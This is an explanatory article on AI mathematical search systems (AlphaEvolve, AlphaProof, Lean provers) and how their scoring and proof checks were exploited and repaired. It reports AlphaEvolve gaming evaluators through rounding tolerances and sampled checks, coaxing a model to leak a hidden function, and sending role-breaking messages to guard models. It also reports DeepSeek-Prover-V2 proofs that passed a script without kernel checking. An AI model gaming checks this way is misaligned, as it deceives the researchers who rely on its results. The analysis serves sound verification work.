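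Faster checks were enough for other parts of the paper. Using a gadget with 12 points, the researchers proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, within a factor of 111/110. The previous known factor was 117/116. They also wanted highly regular graphs, known as Ramanujan graphs, that can be split in two with unusually many edges crossing the split. Finding the best split of a large graph takes too long, so each candidate had to include both a graph and a split. The evaluator then only had to test the graph's regularity and count the crossing edges. With this approach, for splits and a related property, the search reached graphs with up to 163 points, where earlier work had stopped at 12.

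### A separate verifier on a home computer

A loop of this kind no longer needs a large laboratory. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, built one in about 400 lines of Python and ran it overnight on a single PC, spending $27.72 on language-model use. The task was to place a given number of circles in a square without overlaps and make the sum of their radii as large as possible.

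A solver might report a packing with slightly larger radii because two circles overlap by a tiny amount. Sander's verifier shares no code with the solver, allows no overlap, and adds up the radii itself. It also shrinks the packing slightly so that rounding errors don't cause it to miss an overlap. This lowers the score very slightly but makes it more certain that the packing is valid.

The loop improved ten records, for packings of between 101 and 114 circles, by 2.4% to 5.4%. Packomania, the website that keeps the records, accepted the new packings. But the simple solver that Sander started with had already beaten all ten records before the language model changed anything, and it accounts for roughly three quarters of the total gain. The packings are real improvements but weak evidence that the search is powerful. A verifier can confirm that a packing is valid, but it doesn't measure how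 hard the packing was to find.

### How much are the results worth?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, similarly doubted in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system's mathematical results mattered much, though he did not argue that they were wrong. He was impressed by the range of problems and by the gains at Google.

His main example was the 48-multiplication scheme. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for real matrices the true count would be between 50 and 144. The version without complex numbers, published within weeks, removed this objection. His doubts about practical value have held up better. For large n-by-n matrices, the simplest scheme by Dumas and colleagues needs about 7.4·n^2.79 operations, while a standard form of Strassen's method needs 6·n^2.81. By that estimate, the newer scheme needs fewer operations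 only once the matrices have about a million rows. Their most efficient variant does better but needs extra conversion steps.

Davis was also unsure about AlphaEvolve's result on the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, while the best upper bound was 868. He thought the theoretical work behind the old record looked more fruitful, and he wanted to hear from experts. The later paper by Georgiev, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues partly answers him, reporting that two of AlphaEvolve's constructions on other problems inspired new papers by Tao.

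Finally, Davis asked the developers to publish their failures and to say how much human work the successes had taken. At the time, they had described only the problems where AlphaEvolve beat the previous record. Georgiev and colleagues have since described 67 problems, including those where it fell short. They report that preparation took up to a few hours per problem on average, and that the language model cost only a few dollars for one easy problem. Those figures may understate the effort on harder problems. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, the experts worked over many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

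## When did AlphaEvolve exploit its evaluators, and what stopped it?

The study of 67 problems is also the best public record of AlphaEvolve gaming its scoring code. Its four authors worked on a new problem every day or two for several months in the first half of 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. Georgiev and colleagues say more loosely that it matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. Some of the matches were on solved problems, where no better result was possible, and other researchers have since beaten some of the improvements.

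AlphaEvolve found many ways to score well without solving the problem. Terence Tao, one of four researchers on the project, wrote in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that it was "extremely good" at this. Most of the loopholes arose because the evaluator's code only approximated the mathematical condition and so checked something slightly easier.

### Distances that were almost equal

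Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Mathematicians already know of convex polygons in which every vertex has three.

Computers usually store decimals to about 16 significant digits, so two distances that are mathematically equal often differ a little in memory. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. The first version of the evaluator therefore accepted distances that agreed to within a small tolerance. AlphaEvolve exploited this tolerance by putting many of the points in almost the same place.

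To see why this works, suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁹ and four points A, B, C and D lie within 10⁻¹⁰ of each other. For any other point P, the triangle inequality gives

|PA − PB| ≤ AB ≤ 10⁻¹⁰,

and the same goes for the other pairs. The four distances pass as equal wherever P is. Now take eight points on a circle, four bunched together at the top and four at the bottom. Different points on a circle always form a convex polygon, and each of these eight has four "equidistant" points in the opposite bunch. A check with this tolerance would announce the solution to an open problem. A smaller tolerance wouldn't help much, because the bunches can shrink too.

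The repaired evaluator scales each polygon to the same overall size, measures how unequal the distances are, and divides the result by the square of the shortest side. In the example, a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ becomes an error of at least 10¹⁰. Dividing by the side itself would still have given smaller bunches a better score, because when the two bunches face each other in the right way, the differences shrink roughly in proportion to the square of a bunch's width. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons with three equal distances but none with four.

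### Getting rid of the tolerance

Tao recommends exact arithmetic where possible. A program that stores fractions as pairs of whole numbers gets exactly 3/10 from 1/10 + 2/10, so it can test for equality without any tolerance. Georgiev and colleagues took a similar approach to a problem about how often a set of points can lie on a set of lines, allowing only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions. Some arrangements of points and lines don't fit on a whole-number grid, so this search can never find them.

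Exact arithmetic is also slow. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the team wrote a fast evaluator that used ordinary decimals, which they knew AlphaEvolve could exploit, and a slower one that used fractions. For a related bound on how densely spheres can fill space, they had to use fractions and extra digits.

A tolerance is safe if someone has proved that it is small enough. For AlphaEvolve's kissing arrangement of 593 spheres, the score was the total overlap between spheres. The search got this total below about 10⁻²⁰, and a mathematical argument then showed that an exact arrangement exists close to the approximate one. For spherical designs, which are sets of points whose average stands in for the average over a whole sphere, the team accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸ and has not yet proved that exact designs exist nearby. Some of these sets would beat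 the published ones, but they remain very good candidates until that is proved.

The team added some guards to block exploits it could foresee. One problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of the same width can all touch each other. A candidate could exploit rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube. In another problem, about points that avoid forming convex polygons, the evaluator gave a candidate a score of minus infinity if two points were too close together or three were nearly in line. Both rules may occasionally reject a valid arrangement, but this does little harm in a long search.

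### Conditions checked only at sample points

Many of the problems require a function that meets some condition everywhere, such as never being negative. Code that tests only sample points can miss violations between them. For example, cos(20πx) equals 1 at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but falls to −1 halfway between each pair, so a check at every tenth would pass it as positive. Georgiev and colleagues name positivity as one of the conditions whose checks had this flaw.

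Their first problem had a similar fault. It asks how large the smallest overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself can be, relative to the function's overall size. The score depended on integrals that the code could only estimate. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and every time it eventually found a highly irregular one that made the estimate inaccurate and the score impossibly high.

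The team did not return to this problem, but they say they would allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The code can score these exactly. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, and its overlap with a shifted copy changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of the step width, so checking those shifts covers all the others. This kind of set-up had worked on several related problems, and in one of them it lowered an upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

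If the candidates have to stay general, the evaluator can allow for the worst case between samples. Suppose a function's slope is never steeper than L and the samples are a distance h apart. Every point is within h/2 of a sample, so the function can't drop more than Lh/2 below the nearest sampled value. If every sampled value is at least Lh/2, the function is never negative. The slope of cos(20πx) reaches about 63, so with samples at every tenth, the values would have to be at least 3.1. They are only 1, so the check rejects the function.

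Interval arithmetic automates this sort of reasoning. The computer stores a lower and an upper limit for each quantity and rounds them outwards at every step, so the true value always lies between them. For example, if x is between 0 and 0.1, then x² is between 0 and 0.01, and −x is between −0.1 and 0. The function x² − x + 0.3 is therefore between 0.2 and 0.31, so one short calculation proves that it is positive at all of the infinitely many points in that range.

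The limits this method gives can be wider than the function's true range. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, the same steps give limits of −0.14 and 0.26, which don't show that the function is positive there, although it is. Splitting the interval into smaller pieces solves the problem. For x between 0.49 and 0.51, for example, the limits are 0.0301 and 0.0701, both positive.

### Joining the dots

The team tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover the answer to a solved problem: how few triangles a large graph can have, given the share of possible edges it contains. Alexander Razborov had worked out the exact curve for this minimum. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 idealised graphs, each giving one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, giving better scores to smaller areas.

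AlphaEvolve soon got an area smaller than the true curve allows. A graph with half of all possible edges need not have any triangles, while one with two thirds of the edges must have at least 2/9, or 0.222, of all possible triangles. A straight line between those two points passes through 0.111 at the midpoint, but Razborov's formula gives 0.119 there, because the true curve bulges upwards between the points. AlphaEvolve had chosen valid graphs, but placed them so that the lines between them cut off as much of the bulges as possible. The points on those lines that fell below the curve represented graphs that can't exist.

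The repaired score relies on the fact that the true curve never falls as the share of edges grows and never rises more than three times as fast as that share. So at the midpoint, the two graphs in the example prove only that the minimum is no more than 0.222. That bound is nearly twice the real value, but AlphaEvolve can lower it only by supplying more graphs in the gap. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

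### Sofas that pass through walls

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions and rotations. The evaluator started with a shape that filled the corridor and removed every part that left the corridor along that path.

If the code checks only the listed positions, a sofa can jump through the corner between two of them, which video game players call clipping. To prevent this, the team counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times. For example, if no part of the sofa moves more than 0.001 between two positions, any part at least 0.001 from the walls in both positions must have stayed inside the corridor in between.

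AlphaEvolve then found a sofa with an area within 0.02% of the maximum possible, which is about 2.2195. In a variant where the sofa has to turn both left and right, AlphaEvolve came within 1.5% of the best known area.

The team also tried a three-dimensional corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software didn't work because its rounding errors built up over thousands of steps. Instead, they represented the sofa as a cloud of points, moved it along the path in very small steps, and counted the cells that stayed inside the corridor throughout. The new sofa has a proven volume of at least 1.81, which is larger than their estimates for the two earlier designs, 1.7391 and 1.7699. The team thinks the true volume is about 1.84, so the conservative count may have missed about 0.03.

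### Programs scored on too few cases

In Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025-by-2025 grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy arrangement for an n-by-n grid uses 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for the contest's grid. When n is a perfect square, as 2025 is, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, or 2,112 tiles.

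The prompt asked for a program that works for every n, but the evaluator ran each program only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for all of those. On other sizes, the same kind of program was only sometimes optimal. The prompt can influence what the language model writes, but only the score determines which programs are kept, and the score didn't include other sizes.

Every tiling that counted was valid, and 2025 is 45², so the programs did answer the contest question. I would not call this gaming in the same sense as the bunched points, but it does show how closely a search fits the cases its evaluator covers. Scoring programs on all sizes is the obvious fix, and Georgiev and colleagues suggest it as a next experiment. That search may be harder, since the best construction for general n differs slightly from the one for perfect squares.

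### Language models inside the evaluator

For two games, the team let the evolved programs query language models during scoring. Each evaluation needed dozens or hundreds of calls, so the models had to be cheap.

In one game the program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 units for a correct guess. It lost one unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and ten each time it asked a simple question to a language model that had been given the function. The model had instructions never to reveal the function. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones phrased their questions so that the model mentioned the function in its answer, and from then on the search mostly made programs faster at getting the model to do this.

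The team then limited the model to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This closed the leak, since a single word can't contain a formula. The answers were still often wrong, especially on harder functions. The programs beat versions that couldn't consult a language model, but they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

The other game was a logic puzzle. Three doors hid $0, $100 and $110, and three guards had different rules about when to tell the truth. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

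Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. It averaged only $83, because the convoluted questions that such puzzles require confused the cheap models playing the guards. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then began manipulating the models with messages meant to make them drop their roles and tell the truth, and the average rose in steps to a perfect $110.

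The exploit in this game began when the evaluator marked down a correct solution. The easiest way to recover the lost points was to attack the model playing the guards, which had made the mistake. A more capable model would have removed much of that incentive, though perhaps not the vulnerability. A safer design would have programs ask their questions in a small formal language, so that ordinary code could compute each guard's answer. The team reports no fix for this game, which they describe as somewhat artificial.

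### How people noticed, and what the repairs cost

People noticed the failures because a score was implausibly good or the output looked wrong; none of the evaluators detected them. Solved problems made errors easier to spot. The triangle score, for example, was below a proven minimum, so it had to be wrong.

This warning sign appears only if the exploit's score goes past a known limit. In the overlap problem, mathematicians have proved that the best constant lies between 0.37 and 0.411, so a score of 0.42 is obviously fake, but a fake 0.40 would look like a discovery until somebody recomputed the integrals. For one set of problems, about polynomials whose size stays nearly constant on a circle, the team rechecked the final results with a finer grid of sample points than the search had used.

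A surprising score can also result from a human mistake. The team once asked AlphaEvolve to confirm their conjecture about which values satisfy a certain polynomial inequality. The search kept failing to rule out some values they expected it to exclude. When they looked at the polynomials it had produced, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of their own assumptions. They corrected the conjecture, and another mathematician later proved the new version.

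Tao writes that designing an evaluator that can't be exploited takes a "non-trivial amount of human effort". *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* reports the same experience. The mathematicians spent more time reworking the score until it matched what they meant than tuning the model. For instance, they had to decide when their formula must strictly decrease and when it could stay level for a few steps. But Tao notes that his team could often adapt the checking code from one problem to similar ones, and the sofa variants are an example.

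## How does Lean check a proof, and how do AI provers search against it?

Tao's team had to write scoring code for each new kind of problem, and each version could have its own loophole. Lean uses the same checker for every theorem, so the only new part is the statement to prove.

Lean is one of several programs known as proof assistants. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's community library. A new proof can cite any of them.

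### A three-line theorem

This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line contains the statement that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The other two lines are tactics, commands that build the proof. The first tactic assumes that P and Q are true and names this assumption h, which leaves "Q and P" to prove. The second combines the two halves of h in the opposite order.

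Lean processes this text in two stages. A part of Lean called the elaborator runs the tactics, looks up the notation and fills in everything the author left out. The result is a proof term, an expression in Lean's core language:

`fun P Q h ↦ And.intro h.right h.left`

The kernel, a much smaller program, then checks this term. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of the type "natural number". A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel works out the type of the term piece by piece:

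1. The assumption h is a proof of "P and Q", so `h.right` is a proof of Q and `h.left` is a proof of P.
2. `And.intro` combines a proof of Q and a proof of P into a proof of "Q and P".
3. The whole function therefore turns a proof of "P and Q" into a proof of "Q and P", which is what the theorem states.

If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, the function would return a proof of "P and Q". The types wouldn't match, and Lean would reject the proof.

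This check does not require trusting the elaborator. Tactics are programs that anyone can write, and they can do anything other programs can, including changing files. Some of Mathlib's tactics run long searches. But a tactic must produce a proof term, and if a bug makes the term wrong, the kernel rejects it. AlphaEvolve's search heuristics were similarly free in how they produced their results.

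### What a proof may assume

Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof. Anyone who proved it could prove every other statement, because any statement follows from a contradiction. For example, if 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number equals 0. So 4 and 5 both equal 0, and therefore 2 + 2 = 5.

A kernel bug that allows a proof of `False` is therefore far more serious than a loophole in one of AlphaEvolve's evaluators. A prover that found such a proof could reuse the same few lines to "solve" every problem in its training set, whereas the bunched points that wrongly passed the distance check were useless on other problems.

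Every proof also depends on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. The theorem above uses none, but most of Mathlib relies on three standard ones:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes it possible to treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` provides an element of any type that is known to have one.

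Mathematicians have good reasons to accept this foundation. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Werner encoded ordinary set theory in this kind of type theory. Werner also encoded a version of the type theory in set theory with extra axioms about very large sets.

A Lean user can assume more than this. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof by adding an axiom that can prove anything. Lean accepts it with a warning so that people can work on unfinished files. Users can also declare their own axioms, including false ones.

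The risk from the command `native_decide` is less obvious. Lean can prove some statements by calculation, such as that a particular number is prime. Normally the kernel does the calculation, which can be slow. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and adopts the answer as an axiom. The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler and every piece of fast code that a library substitutes for a slower definition. If one of those substitutes disagrees with the original definition, somebody can use the difference to prove something false.

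### Four levels of checking

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes four increasingly strict checks, each of which also catches the problems that the earlier ones catch.

| Check | What the user does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean build | Compiles the file and sees no errors or warnings | Catches gaps in the theorem's own proof and honest bugs in tactics |
| List of axioms | Asks Lean which axioms the theorem depends on | Catches `sorry` in earlier results, extra axioms and native calculation |
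| Fresh replay | Runs lean4checker, which sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches code that added a theorem without the kernel's approval, and bugs in how Lean keeps track of checked results |
| Comparator | Checks the proof against a separate, trusted copy of the statement | Catches altered statements, attacks during the build, and bugs in a single kernel |

A file can build, and the editor can show a mark of approval next to a theorem, even when the theorem cites a lemma whose only proof is `sorry`. Listing the axioms the theorem depends on reveals the gap. But neither the mark nor the list is much use if the file contains code that interferes with Lean itself.

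How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. Lean's developers call a proof attempt honest if it is meant to produce a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes. They call it malicious if it is meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and they count all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its output has much the same incentive as an attacker. The Lean Language Reference recommends using comparator for any proof that might be malicious.

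Even a fresh replay can miss a change to the statement. Lean lets users define new notation, so a file could give a familiar symbol a new meaning just before the theorem. The theorem would look right, but the kernel would correctly accept a proof of a different statement. Lean4checker also trusts the format of the compiled files it reads, and an attacker could have tampered with those files.

Comparator deals with these problems by separating the statement from the untrusted code:

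1. A trusted person writes the theorem statement in a "challenge" file, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The prover supplies a "solution" file. Comparator builds it in a sandbox, because building the file runs any code that it contains.
3. A tool exports the resulting statements, definitions and proof terms as plain data. The tactics and notation that produced them are gone, so there is nothing left to run.
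4. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the theorem and the definitions it depends on match the challenge file, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. Lean's kernel checks the exported proof again. The user can also require approval from nanoda, a separate kernel in the programming language Rust.

Proofs that use `native_decide` can't pass comparator at all, because the external checkers have no access to Lean's compiler.

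Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, warns users not to compile the solution file before running comparator, since its code could change the challenge file. The guarantee also depends on the sandbox, comparator's own code, Lean's logic, and there being no bug that affects every kernel in use. Comparator also can't check whether the trusted person wrote the statement they intended.

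This is a lot of work to repeat for each of millions of training attempts. Lean users in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion wanted the same comparison for AI training and benchmarks, ideally in a version fast enough to use during training. A loop can also save the strict check for its final results, as Nagda and colleagues did with their gadgets.

### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof scores partly finished proofs, which FunSearch wasn't designed to do. Its neural network estimates how close each proof is to completion, but Lean still does the final check.

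AlphaProof treats a proof as a single-player game (Hubert et al.). The position is the list of assumptions and remaining goals, and a move is one tactic. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search tries the suggestions in Lean, keeps the valid ones, and spends most of its time on the branches that look closest to a proof. A bad estimate slows the search but can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

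Each tactic carries a one-point penalty, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need three and five more tactics, the remaining penalty is five, not eight. Hubert and colleagues chose to count only the longest branch because this encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

The network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib's human-written proofs. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million ordinary maths problems into Lean, usually in several ways, which gave about 80 million formal statements.

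For each attempt, AlphaProof chose at random whether to prove a statement or disprove it. Only successful proofs and disproofs went into the training data. The system most often chose problems that it had never tried or could solve only some of the time. It was a thousandth as likely to choose a statement that it proved every time, and it never retried one that it had disproved. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the translation took about 100,000 more.

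Without a final check, some of the shortcuts in this set-up could let invalid proofs through. For example, to test a tactic on one goal, AlphaProof's software temporarily fills the other goals using a private axiom that works like `sorry`. A proof that kept this axiom could prove anything. So the software runs each finished proof and the full statement through the ordinary Lean program, and confirms that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. In terms of Lean's four levels, this check is a clean build plus a list of axioms.

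### Why a wrong translation can still be good training material

Many of the 80 million statements probably don't match the problems they came from. Human experts who examined translations of 50 Olympiad problems judged 60% of them correct.

Suppose the original problem is to show that n² > n for every whole number n greater than 1, and the translation leaves out "greater than 1". The formal statement is false, since 1² = 1, and AlphaProof can correctly disprove it with that example. Or suppose the translation requires n to be both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so any conclusion has a valid proof of a line or two, though there isn't much to learn from it.

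In both cases, AlphaProof earns its reward for a correct argument about the statement it was given. Bad translations therefore mainly waste computing time, and AlphaProof limits the waste by moving on from statements it can easily settle. A wrong answer key is worse, because it rewards false answers and penalises true ones.

The translation matters much more when people want the answer to the original question, so experts wrote the formal statements for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by hand. They didn't manage to formalise one of the combinatorics problems on the first day.

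### Training on variants of one problem

AlphaProof can also continue training while it works on a hard problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove them along with the original, and learns from its successes. Some of the variants may be false, which again does no harm.

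Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past IMO problems and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They excluded Olympiad geometry because Mathlib lacked many of the necessary definitions.

| Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
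| 500 TPU-days with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof's results kept improving with more compute, with no sign of the decline that Gao and colleagues saw when they optimised against a learned reward model. But the gains varied by subject. Even with the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the IMO's combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

At the 2024 IMO, some problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. A language model guessed 500 answers to each, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each guess. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to the hardest. It then needed two to three days of training on variants of each of the three problems it solved, including the hardest, which only five human contestants had solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it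 scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

Its proofs can be inelegant. Hubert and colleagues published one, for a Putnam problem about an integral, that includes an unnecessary case in which there are no real numbers. Lean accepts the proof because every step is valid.

### One reward for the proof, or one for each tactic?

Most systems that train on Lean's verdicts use a single pass-or-fail reward for the whole proof, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), for example, the model gets one fixed reward if Lean accepts the complete proof and another if Lean finds an error or runs out of time.

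However, a failed proof provides little information. A common training method has the model write several proofs of the same theorem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all of them fail, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing, even if one attempt was nearly right.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used Lean's error messages to reward individual tactics as well. In a successful proof, every tactic gets 1 point. In a failed one, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the rest get −0.1. The method then subtracts the share of attempts at that theorem that succeeded. If two attempts in eight succeed, for example, a tactic scores

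- 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 in a successful proof,
- −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 before the first error in a failed proof, and
- −0.1 − 0.25 = −0.35 from the first error onwards.

The model also gets the usual pass-or-fail reward for the whole proof. When every attempt fails, it can still learn from the difference between −0.05 and −0.1.

The gains were small. One model solved 56.7% of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. Pass-or-fail training raised this to about 57.9%, and adding the tactic rewards brought it to 59.2%. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, neither method improved on the original 19.1%. A second model improved by less than a point on both sets, and many of the results varied by half a point or more between evaluations. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) had also tried rewards based on Lean's detailed feedback, but they saw no benefit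 and kept the pass-or-fail reward.

Tactic rewards give a model something new to game, because Lean reports no error for a tactic that is valid but useless. If each valid step earned a positive reward, a model could collect points by proving 1 = 1 repeatedly. Kim and Yun limit this by giving every tactic in a failed proof a negative score. But a model can still reduce its penalty by delaying the first error, and useless steps in a successful proof earn full credit.

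In Kim and Yun's experiments, average proof length stayed stable, so the models don't seem to have padded their proofs. With the tactic rewards alone, training levelled off early, and the first model scored 56.8% on MiniF2F, almost the same as before training. A model that games these rewards learns bad habits and wastes computing time, but its false proofs still fail because the kernel doesn't use the tactic rewards.

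Kim and Yun's time limit also caused false rejects that did little harm. They counted a proof as a failure if Lean took more than 15 seconds to check it. Raising the limit to 30 seconds sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the shorter limit encouraged simpler proofs. A five-second limit was too strict and gave the worst results.

### Lean provers in late 2026

A model no longer needs special training to do well at proving theorems in Lean. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model with public weights, tools for writing and testing Lean code. The model proved 670 of the 672 Putnam competition problems in PutnamBench, at an average cost of $0.17 each, including failed attempts. Several other systems have solved all 672.

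AlphaProof had solved 56.1% of a held-out part of the same collection, using 500 TPU-days per problem. The comparison isn't exact, because the problem sets differ and newer models may have seen solutions during training. The 2026 IMO is a cleaner test because its problems are recent. EUREKA proved five of the six, and three other systems proved all six.

EUREKA runs a simple loop in which the model reads the statement, plans a proof, and tests possible steps in Lean, up to 32 at a time. If a run ends without an accepted proof, a new one starts from the saved file and notes. The first runs proved 83.4% of the 2,012 entries in eight benchmarks, and restarts raised this to 94.2%. Lean took only about 9% of the running time, and the language model most of the rest. Ganguly and colleagues also cite a study of open problems posed by Paul Erdős, in which an elaborate agent solved nine. A basic loop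 that alternated between a language model and Lean solved the same nine, though at greater cost on the hardest.

The model's instructions said that every statement was provable and that it should keep going until a proof passed, which strongly encouraged it to produce something Lean would accept. But separate runs proved that the statements in at least ten of the program-verification tasks were false. EUREKA accepts a proof only after comparator has checked it against the original statement. The model works in a container without internet access and can't reach comparator, which receives only the finished file.

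EUREKA did worst on a benchmark about random processes, where it proved 354 of 450 statements. Of the 96 it missed, 93 involved objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define, so the statements had to list the objects' properties as assumptions. Lean can check a proof about anything people can state in its language, but for some areas of mathematics they still have to write the definitions.

Other provers now handle advanced theorems. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* lists 264 solved problems for the leading system, Axiom Prover, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Mathematicians had already proved many of these theorems on paper, and the challenge is to write a complete formal proof. A problem counts as solved only if comparator accepts the proof, according to Reservoir's *Lean Eval* page.

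The proofs can also be very long. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and has 13 million lines. Nobody will read a proof that long, so confidence in the result depends on the checking software and on the much shorter statement of the theorem.

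## Have AI systems got false proofs past Lean?

Yes, but the known cases differ. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek learned in training to write "proofs" that DeepSeek's checking script counted as correct, although they never reached Lean's kernel. In 2026 people used AI to search for bugs in the kernel itself and found several. One of these let a false disproof of a famous conjecture pass both the official kernel and an outdated copy of a second kernel. There is still no public example of an AI system attacking the kernel unasked, and specialists disagree about how reassuring that is.

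### Proofs that never reached the kernel

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two provers, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. In each round of reinforcement learning, a model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems and earned a reward of 1 for every proof that passed the Lean check.

The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a record at the time. The smaller one solved 13 that the larger one had not, which the team reported as an unexpected case of "skill discovery". The smaller model's proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into an ordinary number. In hindsight, the scores looked odd, because when both models wrote proofs without reasoning in words first, the small one solved 23 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and the large one only 16.

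Outsiders noticed the problem almost at once. In Jiang's discussion thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a Lean user pointed out that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix relied on the `apply?` tactic and otherwise proved almost nothing.

The `apply?` tactic searches Lean's library for a result that fits the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorry`, which normally triggers a warning. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, that warning could disappear. Lean sorts its types into levels, and `Cardinal.toNat` could leave one of these levels undetermined. When this was combined with `apply?`, Lean dropped the theorem without a warning or an error and did not send the proof to the kernel.

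Huajian Xin, who worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that prover's script used Lean's messages to judge proofs and that the new prover's script probably did the same. Two layers therefore failed, because Lean's front end printed no warning and DeepSeek's script treated the lack of a warning as acceptance.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the checks DeepSeek could have run. One of the stricter ones would have missed the problem too, because there was no theorem left to examine.

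| Check in Lean 4.9.0 | Result for the bad proofs |
|---|---|
| Compile the file | No errors |
| List the theorem's axioms | Lean complains that the theorem doesn't exist |
| Replay the stored proofs through the kernel | No errors, because Lean never stored the theorem |
| Compare the file with a reference copy of the statement | The tool reports that the theorem is missing |

A program for marking students' Lean exercises already made the last of these comparisons, and comparator makes it now.

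Lean users confirmed three bad proofs, the two in the appendix and one among the 222 published solutions to MiniF2F's validation problems. Removing the MiniF2F one lowers the validation score by 0.4 percentage points. None of the 217 test solutions used `apply?`. *ProofGate*, an audit of published Lean proofs, found no `sorry` in 635 MiniF2F proofs by the provers DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina. It covered 438 DeepSeek proofs, one fewer than the company had released, so it probably left out the bad one. Cheating was evidently rare on MiniF2F. The 13 extra Putnam solutions were more doubtful because the suspicious function was common in the small model's work.

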